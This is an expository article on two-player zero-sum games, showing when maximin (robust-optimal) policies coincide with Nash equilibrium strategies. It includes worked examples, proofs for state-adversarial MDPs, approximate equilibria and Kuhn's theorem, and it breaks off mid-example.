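# When the policy with the best worst case is a Nash equilibrium strategy: zero-sum games and robust control

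## Worst-case return, equilibrium and the terms they need

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, two-handed poker or a penalty kick, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Game theory has two criteria for playing such a game well. The first is to choose the strategy that does best against the most damaging opponent. The second is to choose a strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Under certain conditions, the two criteria pick out exactly the same strategies, even though the first ranks single strategies and the second describes pairs.

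Robust control is the branch of engineering that looks for controllers that perform acceptably even when the model behind them is wrong. An engineer can treat the error in the model as an opponent in a zero-sum game. When the policy with the best worst case is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, a method that finds equilibria also finds robust controllers.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis on game-playing programs, illustrates worst-case reasoning with two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the reply. The other wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses the queen to one. A player who reasons from the worst case takes the pawn, however unlikely the bad reply is. Ignoring that likelihood seems sensible against a strong chess player, but less so when the outcome depends on the weather.

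### One small game

When each player has finitely many options, a table of numbers describes the whole game. The row player picks a row and the column player picks a column at the same time, and the entry where they meet is the row player's payoff. Raghavan points out in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that one table is enough because the column player's payoff is the same number with its sign reversed. The row player is therefore the maximiser and the column player the minimiser.

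The following game comes from *Equilibrium Computation in Games*, lecture slides by the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel. The margins show the lowest number in each row and the highest in each column.

| | l | r | lowest in row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| highest in column | 1 | 2 | |

A pure strategy is a choice made without any randomness, which here means a single row or column. If the row player picks T, they receive at least 0 whatever the column player does. If they pick B, they may lose 2. The worst-case return, also called the guarantee, is therefore 0 for T and −2 for B, so the best guarantee in pure strategies is 0. Playing l caps the row player's return at 1 and playing r caps it at 2, so the column player's best cap is 1.

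Because there is a gap between 0 and 1, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against one fixed strategy of the opponent. The column player's best response to T is r, the row player's best response to r is B, the column player's best response to B is l, and the row player's best response to l is T, which starts the cycle again. So no cell of the table is a pair of mutual best responses, as an equilibrium requires. If the players may not randomise, T has the best worst case but is not part of any equilibrium.

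### What randomising changes

A mixed strategy is a random choice, made once before play, among pure strategies. Suppose the row player picks T with probability p and B otherwise. The expected payoff is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 against l and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against r. The guarantee is the smaller of these two numbers. The column player can't lower it by mixing, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against l and r.

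At p = 1 the guarantee is 0, as before. Lowering p raises it, because r was the damaging reply and B does well against r. The guarantee stops rising where the two lines cross, at 3p − 2 = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 4/5 and a payoff of 0.4 against either reply. Below p = 4/5, l is the damaging reply, so the guarantee falls again. The robust-optimal strategy, the one with the highest worst-case return, is therefore to play T with probability 4/5.

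If the column player picks l with probability q, row T yields q and row B yields 2 − 4q, and the row player can get at most the larger of the two. Both equal 0.4 at q = 2/5, so the column player can hold the row player to 0.4. The row player can also secure 0.4, so neither can improve alone, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel gives a shortcut for finding the probabilities, which are inversely proportional to the payoff differences in each player's own rows or columns. The entries of T differ by 1 and those of B by 4, so the row player picks T with probability 4/5 and B with probability 1/5.

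The 0.4 is an expected payoff. Against l, the mixing row player still loses 2 on one play in five. The worst case here is the opponent's choice that gives the row player the lowest average payoff, so the payoffs need to be numbers whose average the players care about. Von Stengel's penalty kick meets this requirement because its payoff is the probability of a goal.

The 4/5 mixture is also not the best reply to every opponent. Against a column player who always chooses r, it yields 0.4 while B yields 2. Against one who tosses a fair coin, it yields 0.4 on average while T yields 0.5. The robust-optimal strategy gives up these gains to guarantee an expected return of at least 0.4 against any opponent.

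Being a best response to an equilibrium strategy is a weaker condition than being an equilibrium strategy. When the row player mixes at 4/5, l and r give the column player the same expected loss, so every column strategy is a best response, including l played for certain. Yet l for certain is not part of an equilibrium, because the row player would switch to T and get 1. Only the 2/5 mixture gives the row player nothing to gain by switching.

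### The same ideas in symbols

Write aᵢⱼ for the payoff in row i and column j, x for the row player's mixed strategy and y for the column player's. The expected payoff is

u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The guarantee of x and the cap set by y are

g(x) = the minimum of u(x, y) over all y,
c(y) = the maximum of u(x, y) over all x.

A strategy x is robust-optimal, or maximin, if no other strategy has a higher g. It is a best response to y if u(x, y) = c(y), and y is a best response to x if u(x, y) = g(x). When both hold, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game this amounts to saying that, for every alternative x′ and y′,

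u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′).

Mathematicians call such a pair a saddle point because the payoff surface is shaped like a saddle there, with a maximum as x varies and a minimum as y varies.

One inequality holds for every pair of strategies, equilibrium or not:

g(x) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ c(y).

The left half is true because g(x) is the payoff against the worst reply to x, and y is only one of the possible replies. The right half is true for the mirror-image reason. Every guarantee therefore lies at or below every cap, and in particular the best guarantee lies at or below the best cap:

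max g(x) ≤ min c(y).

Max-min never exceeds min-max. Von Stengel calls this the easy part. The inequality doesn't depend on probabilities, so it also holds for the pure strategies in the example, where it is 0 ≤ 1. Finding out when the two sides are equal is harder. When they are, the number they share is the value of the game, which is 0.4 in the example with mixing.

The same inequality supplies a measure of how far a pair is from equilibrium. The equilibrium gap of (x, y) is c(y) − g(x). It is zero exactly when both halves of the inequality are equalities, which is to say when x and y are best responses to each other. Take p = 3/4 and q = 1/2 in the example. The guarantee is 0.25, the cap is 0.5 and the gap is 0.25. Since no strategy can guarantee more than 0.5, the row player knows that 3/4 falls short of the best guarantee by at most 0.25, and knows it without having solved the game.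 (The true shortfall is 0.15.)

For finite tables with mixed strategies the two sides are always equal. This is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved. In Raghavan's statement, every finite table has strategies x and y and a single number v such that

Σᵢ xᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ ≤ v for every row i.

The left condition means that x guarantees the row player at least v, and the right condition means that y limits the row player to at most v. No guarantee can exceed a limit, so the highest guarantee and the lowest limit both equal v. According to Raghavan, the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected the opposite, that some games have no value even with mixed strategies.

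Two decades later, Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined equilibrium for games with any finite number of players. He proved that an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists when each player has finitely many pure strategies, and noted that in the two-player zero-sum case its existence is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, added that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are the pairs of opposing "good strategies", which is the original form of the agreement between the worst-case and equilibrium accounts.

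### What sequential play adds

In most control problems, the agent acts, the situation changes, and the agent observes something and acts again. In principle, a table can still represent such a problem. Raghavan describes how to reduce a finite game to a single simultaneous move in which each player picks a master plan for the entire game.

His illustration is a guessing game. One player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other guesses until correct, hears "high" or "low" after each miss, and pays the first player one unit per guess. One master plan for the guesser is to guess 2, then 3 if that was low or 1 if it was high. Leaving out the obviously bad plans, the guesser has five, so the game becomes a table with three rows and five columns. The picker's best pure guarantee is 1, the guesser's best pure cap is 2, and the game's value with mixing is 9/5.

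A plan has to cover every situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that the plan's own earlier moves rule out, as Leyton-Brown and Wright note in the university lecture *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*. The number of plans therefore grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If the two players play the T/B game twice and see both moves after the first round, the row player needs one opening move and one move for each of the four ways the opening round can go, which makes 2⁵ = 32 plans. For ten rounds, the number of plans has more than 100,000 digits. This growth is why a description that follows play step by step is of interest.

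Such a description has to record what each player knows. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. The one-round T/B game has one if the row player moves first and the column player then moves without having seen the choice. The value of the game depends on what the players can see, and it is 0.4 when they move simultaneously. If the column player saw the row player's move first, they would answer T with r and B with l, and the value would drop to 0. If the row player instead saw the column player's move first, the value would rise to 1. These two values are the pure max-min and min-max from before.

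Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has its own terms for the concepts of game theory. Schmid pairs agent with player, environment with game, reward with utility and policy with strategy. The basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step t the process is in a state s, which contains everything about the present that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a.

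Turning the agent's problem into a zero-sum game requires an adversary. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) studies one way to add one, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The adversary knows the true state and chooses what the agent observes from a set of permitted reports that depends on that state. It can affect the process only by misleading the agent, because the process continues from the true state and the agent's action.

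The payoff in such a game is the return, the sum of the rewards over time. With π₁ for the agent's policy and π₂ for the adversary's, the expected return is

V(b; π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], where chance draws s₀ from b.

The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, whereas without discounting the sum would be infinite. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore require γ below 1 when play never ends and allow γ = 1 when it stops after a fixed number of steps. The initial distribution b gives the known probabilities of each starting state. The formula includes b because the return is an average over starting states, and the best policy can depend on how those states are weighted. Once b is fixed, the earlier definitions apply unchanged, so the worst-case return of π₁ is the minimum of V(b; π₁, π₂) over the adversary's policies.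 If the two players of the T/B game play two rounds with γ = 0.9, the value is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76.

A policy may depend on the player's history, which is the record of what that player has observed and done so far. A behavioural strategy gives a probability for every available action at each information set, and the player randomises afresh on reaching it. In the two-round T/B game, a behavioural strategy requires five probabilities, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to 32 complete plans. Nash used behavioural strategies in 1951, under the name "behavior parameters", to solve a three-player poker game because many different mixed strategies produced the same behaviour in play.

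In the reference work *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) identifies a policy in reinforcement learning with a behavioural strategy in game theory. A Markovian policy is a narrower kind that uses only the current state or observation. This restriction matters when an agent's observations may be false. Kaplowitz and colleagues argue that an agent with memory can detect patterns in those observations that a memoryless agent must miss.

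The remaining term is perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets what it has observed or done. For such a player, Garrido-Merchán notes, information sets are equivalent to histories of actions and observations. Without perfect recall, a behavioural strategy, which randomises one decision at a time, cannot always match a mixed strategy. Suppose the row player wants to play T twice or B twice, each with probability one half. A mixed strategy does this with one coin toss before play. A behavioural strategy can toss the coin in round one and repeat the result in round two, but only if the player remembers it. A player who has forgotten the result must toss again, and will sometimes play T and then B. Harold Kuhn proved that in finite games, a player with perfect recall can reproduce the effect of any mixed strategy with a behavioural strategy.

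## The proof that the two sets of policies are the same

A finite table has an equilibrium once the players may mix. Whether the strategies with the best guarantee are also the equilibrium strategies is a further question, and the argument that settles it works for much more than tables. Let X be any set of strategies for the maximiser, Y any set for the minimiser and u(x, y) any payoff. X could hold the rows of a table, the mixtures over those rows, or every policy that a controller could run. The guarantee g(x) and the cap c(y) keep their meaning. (With infinitely many replies there may be no lowest payoff. In that case g(x) is the infimum, the highest number that none of the payoffs falls below, and c(y) is the matching supremum.)

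If the game has at least one saddle point, a strategy x is robust-optimal exactly when (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium for some y.

### Both directions, line by line

Start with a Nash equilibrium (x, y). For every alternative x′:

- g(x′) ≤ u(x′, y), because y is one of the replies that x′ may meet.
- u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y), because the maximiser can't gain by leaving x.
- u(x, y) = g(x), because the minimiser can't push the payoff lower by leaving y.

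Together these give g(x′) ≤ g(x), so x is robust-optimal. This direction needs no saddle point other than the equilibrium it starts from. It requires the game to be zero-sum because in other games the opponent may gain nothing by leaving y but still have a reply that hurts the maximiser more. Schmid gives the same argument by contradiction. If x′ had a better guarantee than x, it would also earn more than x against y, and the maximiser would switch to it.

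For the other direction, take a robust-optimal strategy x̂. We need to find an opponent strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with x̂. Let (x₀, y₀) be a saddle point with payoff v.

- g(x̂) = g(x₀) = v, because x₀ is robust-optimal by the argument above, and two strategies with the best guarantee have the same guarantee.
- u(x̂, y′) ≥ v for every y′, which is what a guarantee of v means.
- u(x′, y₀) ≤ v for every x′, because y₀ belongs to a saddle point.
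- u(x̂, y₀) = v, because x̂ earns at least v against any reply, and nothing earns more than v against y₀.
- u(x′, y₀) ≤ u(x̂, y₀) ≤ u(x̂, y′) for every x′ and y′, which is the definition of a saddle point.

So (x̂, y₀) is a Nash equilibrium. Kaplowitz and colleagues use this argument for SA-MDPs, after a longer proof that those games have a saddle point.

The proof uses the saddle point to get y₀, an opponent strategy against which no policy earns more than x̂ guarantees. Without such a strategy, the lowest cap the opponent can put on the payoff may be higher than the best payoff a policy can guarantee. Then x̂ may not form an equilibrium with any opponent strategy, as happened with T in the T/B game without mixing. The same y₀ works for every robust-optimal x̂.

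Baez proves in *Game Theory (Part 17)* that, for tables, equilibrium strategies are maximin. For the converse, in *Game Theory (Part 18)*, he assumes that max-min equals min-max instead of assuming a saddle point. The two assumptions are nearly the same. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025), a paper on contests in which players spread soldiers over several battlefields, proves that for arbitrary sets an equilibrium exists exactly when the two numbers are equal and some strategy on each side reaches them. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Suppose the maximiser names a positive whole number n and receives −1/n, while the minimiser has nothing to decide. The guarantees climb towards 0 and the cap is 0, so the two numbers are equal, but no n reaches 0, so the game has no robust-optimal strategy and no equilibrium.

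The two numbers can also differ when the players can randomise. In one game from the Blotto paper, each player has two soldiers and two battlefields. A battlefield with k₁ of the maximiser's soldiers and k₂ of the minimiser's has payoff (k₁ + 1)/(k₂ + 1). The total payoff is the smaller of the two battlefields' expected payoffs. Splitting the soldiers evenly guarantees the maximiser 2/3, which is the payoff if the minimiser sends both soldiers to one battlefield. No mixture guarantees more, yet the minimiser can't cap the payoff below 1. The even split is therefore robust-optimal but isn't part of any equilibrium. Mixing made the two numbers equal in the T/B game because a mixture's payoff there is the average of the payoffs of its parts. That doesn't hold here, because the total payoff is the smaller of two averages.

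### Several equilibria, one payoff

Suppose a game has two equilibria, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Then

u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁).

Each step replaces one player's strategy and uses the fact that the player can't gain by leaving an equilibrium. For instance, against x₁, the minimiser can't lower the payoff by moving from y₁ to y₂. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all the payoffs in it are equal.

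If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are equilibria, then (x₁, y₂) is also an equilibrium. Its equilibrium gap is zero because x₁ guarantees v and y₂ caps the payoff at v. The equilibria are therefore all the pairs of a robust-optimal strategy and a strategy that sets the lowest cap. The following table has several of each kind of strategy.

| | l | m | r | lowest in row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
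| M | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| highest in column | 1 | 1 | 4 | |

The value is 1. T and M are robust-optimal, l and m set the lowest cap, and all four pairings are equilibria. If the row player works out T and the column player separately works out m, they are in equilibrium without having agreed on one. A control engineer can therefore use the controller from whichever equilibrium a solver returns, because each one has the best guarantee available.

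In a table game, any mixture of T and M also guarantees 1, because its payoff against each column is an average of numbers that are at least 1. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) shows more generally that the equilibria of such a game form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of equilibria is also an equilibrium. Schmid notes that such a game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

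To blend two sequential policies correctly, the average at each state must weight each policy by how likely it is to reach that state. In Schmid's example, one policy reaches a certain state with probability 0.64 and another reaches it with probability 0.04. A half-and-half blend should reach it with probability 0.34, but averaging the policies with equal weights at each state gives 0.25.

The two sets can be the same for the defender in a security game even when the players' payoffs aren't fully opposed. In these games, a defender spreads limited protection over possible targets and an attacker chooses what to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies, which keep the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. The proof matches the game with a zero-sum one. The attacker's equilibrium strategies may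 differ between the two games, so the result covers only the defender.

### A best response to the equilibrium adversary need not be robust

The last line of the proof shows that every robust-optimal policy is a best response to y₀, but a best response to y₀ need not be robust-optimal. In the T/B game, y₀ picks l with probability 2/5. T, B and every mixture of them earn 0.4 against it, so all of them are best responses. Yet T alone guarantees 0, B alone guarantees −2, and only the mixture that plays T with probability 4/5 guarantees 0.4.

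A best response to y₀ may not be an equilibrium strategy, because another reply may be worse for it than y₀. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) distinguishes the two ideas by using "optimal" only for robust-optimal strategies.

An engineer who trains a controller against a fixed equilibrium adversary is looking only for a best response to it. The training may well end at a deterministic controller, since Schmid shows that a deterministic best response always exists. In the T/B game, that controller would play T or B, and neither is robust-optimal.

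The robust-optimal policy must be a best response to y₀, so if y₀ has only one best response, that response is the robust-optimal policy. But when the robust-optimal policy mixes several options, they all earn the same against y₀, so comparing their payoffs against y₀ doesn't determine the right proportions. To check whether a policy is robust, the engineer has to fix the policy and search for its most damaging opponent, which means computing g(x).

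### When the equilibrium is only approximate

Solvers usually stop short of an exact equilibrium. A pair (x, y) is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy:

u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y) + ε for every x′, and u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y) − ε for every y′.

The policy x from such a pair guarantees at least v − 2ε. No reply can take the payoff more than ε below u(x, y), so

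g(x) ≥ u(x, y) − ε.

No strategy of the maximiser can earn more than u(x, y) + ε against y, so c(y) ≤ u(x, y) + ε. No cap is lower than v, which gives

u(x, y) ≥ c(y) − ε ≥ v − ε.

Substituting this into the inequality for g(x) gives g(x) ≥ v − 2ε.

No better bound holds in general. In a game where the row player chooses between a safe row that always pays 0 and a bad row that pays −1 against l and −2 against r, the value is 0. From the pair (bad row, l), each player can gain exactly 1 by switching, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1. The bad row guarantees only −2, which is 2ε below the value.

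In the opposite direction, suppose someone finds x and y separately, each within ε of optimal: g(x) ≥ v − ε and c(y) ≤ v + ε. Then the payoff u(x, y) lies between v − ε and v + ε. The maximiser can get at most v + ε against y, and the minimiser can't push the payoff below v − ε against x. Neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, so the pair is a 2ε-equilibrium. This argument requires max-min and min-max to be equal, because both inequalities use the same v. The bound on the guarantee doesn't require this, because the best guarantee never exceeds the lowest cap in any game.

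The factor of 2 appears because the two players' possible gains can add up. Their sum is the equilibrium gap c(y) − g(x), and g(x) is below v by at most this gap. A solver that reports the gap therefore gives a bound at least as tight as one that reports only the larger gain.

Authors define these measures differently, so published numbers may not be directly comparable. Schmid's formula for an ε-equilibrium bounds how far each policy's guarantee falls short of an optimal policy's, rather than how much a player could gain by switching. By the argument above, the two definitions can differ by a factor of 2. Schmid's "exploitability" is the average of the two players' shortfalls, or half the equilibrium gap. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses the same word for the shortfall of a single strategy, v − g(x). For the T/B pair with a gap of 0.25 (T at 3/4, l at 1/2),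 Schmid's exploitability is 0.125, while Li and Huang's is 0.15 for the row player and 0.10 for the column player.

### Which robust-optimal policy to use

In the three-by-three table, T and M both guarantee 1, so the equivalence doesn't distinguish between them. But T dominates M, because it yields 3 against r while M yields 2, and it is never worse. The column player should never choose r, so the difference matters only if the column player makes a mistake.

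One way to choose between equilibria is to suppose that every player makes each possible mistake with a tiny probability, which makes T strictly better than M. An equilibrium that survives as these probabilities shrink to zero is called trembling-hand perfect. According to *Mistakes in Games* (2019), the trembling-hand perfect equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are the equilibria that use no dominated strategies, and researchers have applied the idea to the final stages of no-limit Texas hold'em.

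Removing dominated strategies is not always enough. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) describes a game by Miltersen and Sørensen called "matching pennies on Christmas day". One player picks heads or tails, and the other wins a dollar by guessing correctly. The first player can also give the guesser an extra dollar, but should never do so. Suppose the guesser sees the gift before guessing. Tossing a coin when there is no gift secures 50 cents on average, which is the most the guesser can guarantee. After a gift the guesser already has a dollar, so always guessing heads in that case does not lower this guarantee. This strategy is robust-optimal, but it can leave the guesser with only $1 after a gift, when a coin toss would secure $1.50 on average.

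Always guessing heads after a gift isn't dominated either, because it does best if gifts come with heads. Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes it by requiring a player's worse mistakes to be far less likely than smaller ones. If the guesser always says heads after a gift, giving the gift with tails is a smaller mistake than giving it with heads, so a gift most likely comes with tails and the guess is wrong.

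Ganzfried (2026) notes in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a Nash equilibrium may prescribe arbitrary behaviour after histories that have probability zero. A robust-optimal policy can play only so badly after an opponent's mistake, because it must earn at least v on average against every opponent, including one who makes the mistake on purpose. It can waste what the opponent has just given away, but its average payoff can't fall below v. Schmid describes a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the policy to be optimal from every position onwards. This standard applies directly to games like chess, where both players see everything and each position starts a smaller game of its own.

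Ganzfried lists nine such refinements that are computable in time polynomial in the size of the game tree for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. They don't always select the same strategies. In his example, a single player either stops and receives 1, or continues to a second choice between 1 and 0. Stopping is better if the player allows for a small chance of slipping at the second choice, but if the player counts on choosing correctly, both plans are equally good. Other refinements treat only the opponent as fallible. One of them, introduced in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022), considers only publicly observable mistakes. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists in every two-player zero-sum sequential game with perfect recall. The choice between refinements depends on who is likely to make mistakes and where, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

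### How much to take from a weak opponent

In the three-by-three table, switching from M to T raises the row player's payoff by 1 against a column player who chooses r, without lowering the guarantee. Switching to B instead would raise the payoff by another 1, but it would lower the guarantee from 1 to −1. In the T/B game, the robust-optimal strategy is unique, so any other strategy has a lower guarantee. Against a column player who always chooses r, playing T less often raises the row player's payoff by 0.1 for every 0.15 it takes off the guarantee.

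Li and Huang study this trade-off in poker-like games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response to any strategy. They build on restricted Nash responses, an earlier method that takes a model of how the opponent plays and solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. At p = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model, which can be very exploitable if the model is wrong. Values in between can be a good compromise. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain of a full best response with 6% of its exploitability.

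Their own method adds a limit on exploitability. The agent watches the opponent, updates its model only where there is firm statistical evidence that the opponent has deviated from equilibrium, and computes a candidate strategy. Before using that strategy, it calculates the worst case over the whole game and discards the strategy if the shortfall exceeds the limit. A wrong model can then reduce the agent's gain, but it can't push the expected loss past the limit.

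Across 24 scripted Leduc opponents, this method gained 6.2 times as much in steady play as a rule that waits for enough evidence and then exploits fully. Every strategy it used stayed within the budget. Li and Huang also mixed the equilibrium strategy with a best response, using the same opponent model, and that mixture had an exploitability of 2.04, against 0.15 for their method. These results come from small games against scripted opponents, and the safety check depends on searching the whole game tree.

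In larger games, even the equilibrium strategy that such methods fall back on is approximate. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) therefore let the player exploit a weak opponent while guaranteeing only the worst-case payoff of the strategy the player actually has, instead of the value of the game. By the bound for approximate equilibria, the worst-case payoff of a strategy from an ε-equilibrium is at most 2ε below the value.

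## Sequential games: where each assumption enters the proof

When a game has a saddle point, the policies with the best worst case are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies, so for a sequential game it remains to prove that a saddle point exists. Von Neumann's theorem proves this for finite tables, in which the players mix over complete plans. But a controller usually chooses an action each time it receives an observation, so an engineer needs a saddle point in behavioural strategies. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that SA-MDPs have one, and their proof uses each assumption for a specific purpose.

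### The model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the SA-MDP. An SA-MDP is a Markov decision process with states S and actions A, plus a set B(s) of permitted reports for each true state s. At each step the adversary picks a report from B(s), and the agent picks an action a after seeing only the report. The agent then earns R(s, a), and the process moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

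Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings and hits a wall because the readings are inaccurate. Here B(s) would contain the positions within the sensor's margin of error. The standard model of a noisy sensor, the partially observable Markov decision process, doesn't cover the worst case because it fixes the probability of each reading in advance. In an SA-MDP, those probabilities depend on the adversary's policy.

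Suppose a dial points to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for naming the position. The adversary may report the true position or the next one round the dial, so B(1) = {1, 2}, B(2) = {2, 3} and B(3) = {3, 1}. (Kaplowitz and colleagues use the same sets of reports in a longer game.) An agent that always believes the report earns nothing if the adversary always reports the next position. No deterministic policy guarantees more than 1/3, which the agent gets by always answering "1".

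If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the reported position and the one before it, it's right half the time, because one of the two is always the true position. The adversary can hold the agent to 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose between its two reports, which leaves the agent with two equally likely positions. The value is therefore 1/2, and the agent has to randomise to guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues prove that SA-MDPs, unlike ordinary Markov decision processes, don't always have a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any randomised one.

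They restrict the adversary to a fixed rule that picks one report for each state. Against an agent that uses only the current report, the restriction costs the adversary nothing. Once the agent's policy π is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own, in which the reports are the actions. The worst-case return V(s) from each state then satisfies

V(s) = the minimum, over reports o in B(s), of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a) + γV(s′)].

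An engineer can compute it by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. But if the agent has a memory, the most damaging report may depend on what the adversary reported earlier. Kaplowitz and colleagues study adversaries with memory, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work.

### The lemma and its conditions

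Lemma 2.1 of Kaplowitz and colleagues is the equality of the two sets of policies for an SA-MDP:

When chance draws s₀ from b, a policy π₁ maximises the minimum of V(b; π₁, π₂) over π₂ if and only if (π₁, π₂) is a Nash equilibrium for some π₂.

The lemma also shows that neither set is empty. It assumes that the state, action and observation sets are finite, every B(s) contains at least one report, rewards are bounded and the initial distribution b is fixed. Both players have perfect recall and may use any behavioural strategy that depends on their full history. Play either stops after N steps, with γ at most 1, or continues forever, with γ below 1.

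The condition that rewards are bounded is redundant because S and A are finite. R assigns one number to each pair of a state and an action, so there are finitely many rewards, and the largest absolute value among them is a bound. Boundedness would be a separate assumption only if S or A were infinite.

The players' histories differ. Before its action at step n, the agent's record is

(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ),

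where each o is a report, while the adversary's record is

(s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …, sₙ).

The adversary knows the true states and everything the agent knows. The agent does not see the true states, but it still has perfect recall, because perfect recall only requires that a player not forget what it knew. The agent's record excludes the rewards. Seeing them could reveal the true state to the agent and would change the game.

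### A finite horizon makes a finite table

If play stops after N steps, each player has finitely many possible histories and finitely many actions at each, and so finitely many complete plans. In the dial game, a plan for the agent is one of three answers to each of three reports, so there are 3³ = 27 plans. A plan for the adversary is one of two reports for each of three positions, so there are 2³ = 8. The game can therefore be written as a table with 27 rows and 8 columns.

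Each entry is the expected return when one plan is played against another, averaged over starting states and transitions. "Believe the report" earns 1 against "always report the truth" and 0 against "always report the next position", while "always answer 1" earns 1/3 in every column. The proof uses the fixed initial distribution b to average over starting states. Without b, a pair of plans would have a separate return for each starting state, and von Neumann's theorem requires a single number in each cell.

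The theorem gives a saddle point (μ*, ν*), where μ* is a mixture of the agent's plans and ν* is a mixture of the adversary's. It applies because the payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of the entries. Raghavan lists later proofs of the theorem by Ville, Kakutani, Loomis, Nash and Owen, any of which would work here. In the dial game, μ* can put probability 1/2 on each of two plans, "believe the report" and "answer with the position before the reported one".

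This saddle point is still a pair of mixtures over complete plans, and the number of plans soon becomes too large for such a mixture to be a practical description of a controller. The next step of the proof turns each mixture into a behavioural strategy.

### Kuhn's theorem

This step uses Kuhn's theorem (1953). If a player has perfect recall, then every mixed strategy of that player has a realisation-equivalent behavioural strategy, meaning one that gives every complete course of play the same probability, whatever the opponent does. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the theorem in this form and allows the other players to use either mixed or behavioural strategies.

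Equivalent strategies need not be the same mixture. In the one-round dial game, μ* uses a single coin toss to decide the agent's response to all three possible reports. The matching behavioural strategy tosses a separate coin for each report, which spreads the probability evenly over eight plans instead of two. Only one report arrives in any play, so an observer could not tell the two strategies apart. *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) gives a similar example with two information sets. A mixed strategy can link decisions that never occur in the same play, but these links do not affect the outcome. Perfect recall preserves the links between successive decisions, which can affect it.

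The conversion uses conditional probability. At an information set I, let h be the player's own record of earlier information sets and actions. Let W(h) be the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to plans that agree with h. The behavioural strategy then plays action a with probability

σ(a | I) = W(h followed by a) / W(h).

If W(h) is zero, the player never reaches I, so the actions there can have any probabilities. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) makes them equally likely.

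To see that this works, multiply the probabilities along a course of play in which the player acts three times:

W(a₁)/1 × W(a₁, a₂)/W(a₁) × W(a₁, a₂, a₃)/W(a₁, a₂) = W(a₁, a₂, a₃).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the probability that the mixed strategy gave to those three actions. The probability of the course of play is this number multiplied by one factor for the opponent and one for chance. The conversion doesn't change the player's factor, so it doesn't change the probability of any outcome against any opponent.

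### Where perfect recall does its work

The formula divides by W(h), so each information set must have a single record h. Perfect recall ensures this because a player who forgets nothing could tell apart two positions with different records, so those positions would belong to different information sets.

An example from Strass shows what happens otherwise. A player chooses L or R and later chooses A or B. The mixed strategy plays L and then B with probability 2/5, and R and then A with probability 3/5. With perfect recall, the second choice has two information sets, one after L and one after R. The formula gives

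- L at the first choice with probability 2/5,
- B after L with probability (2/5)/(2/5) = 1,
- B after R with probability 0/(3/5) = 0.

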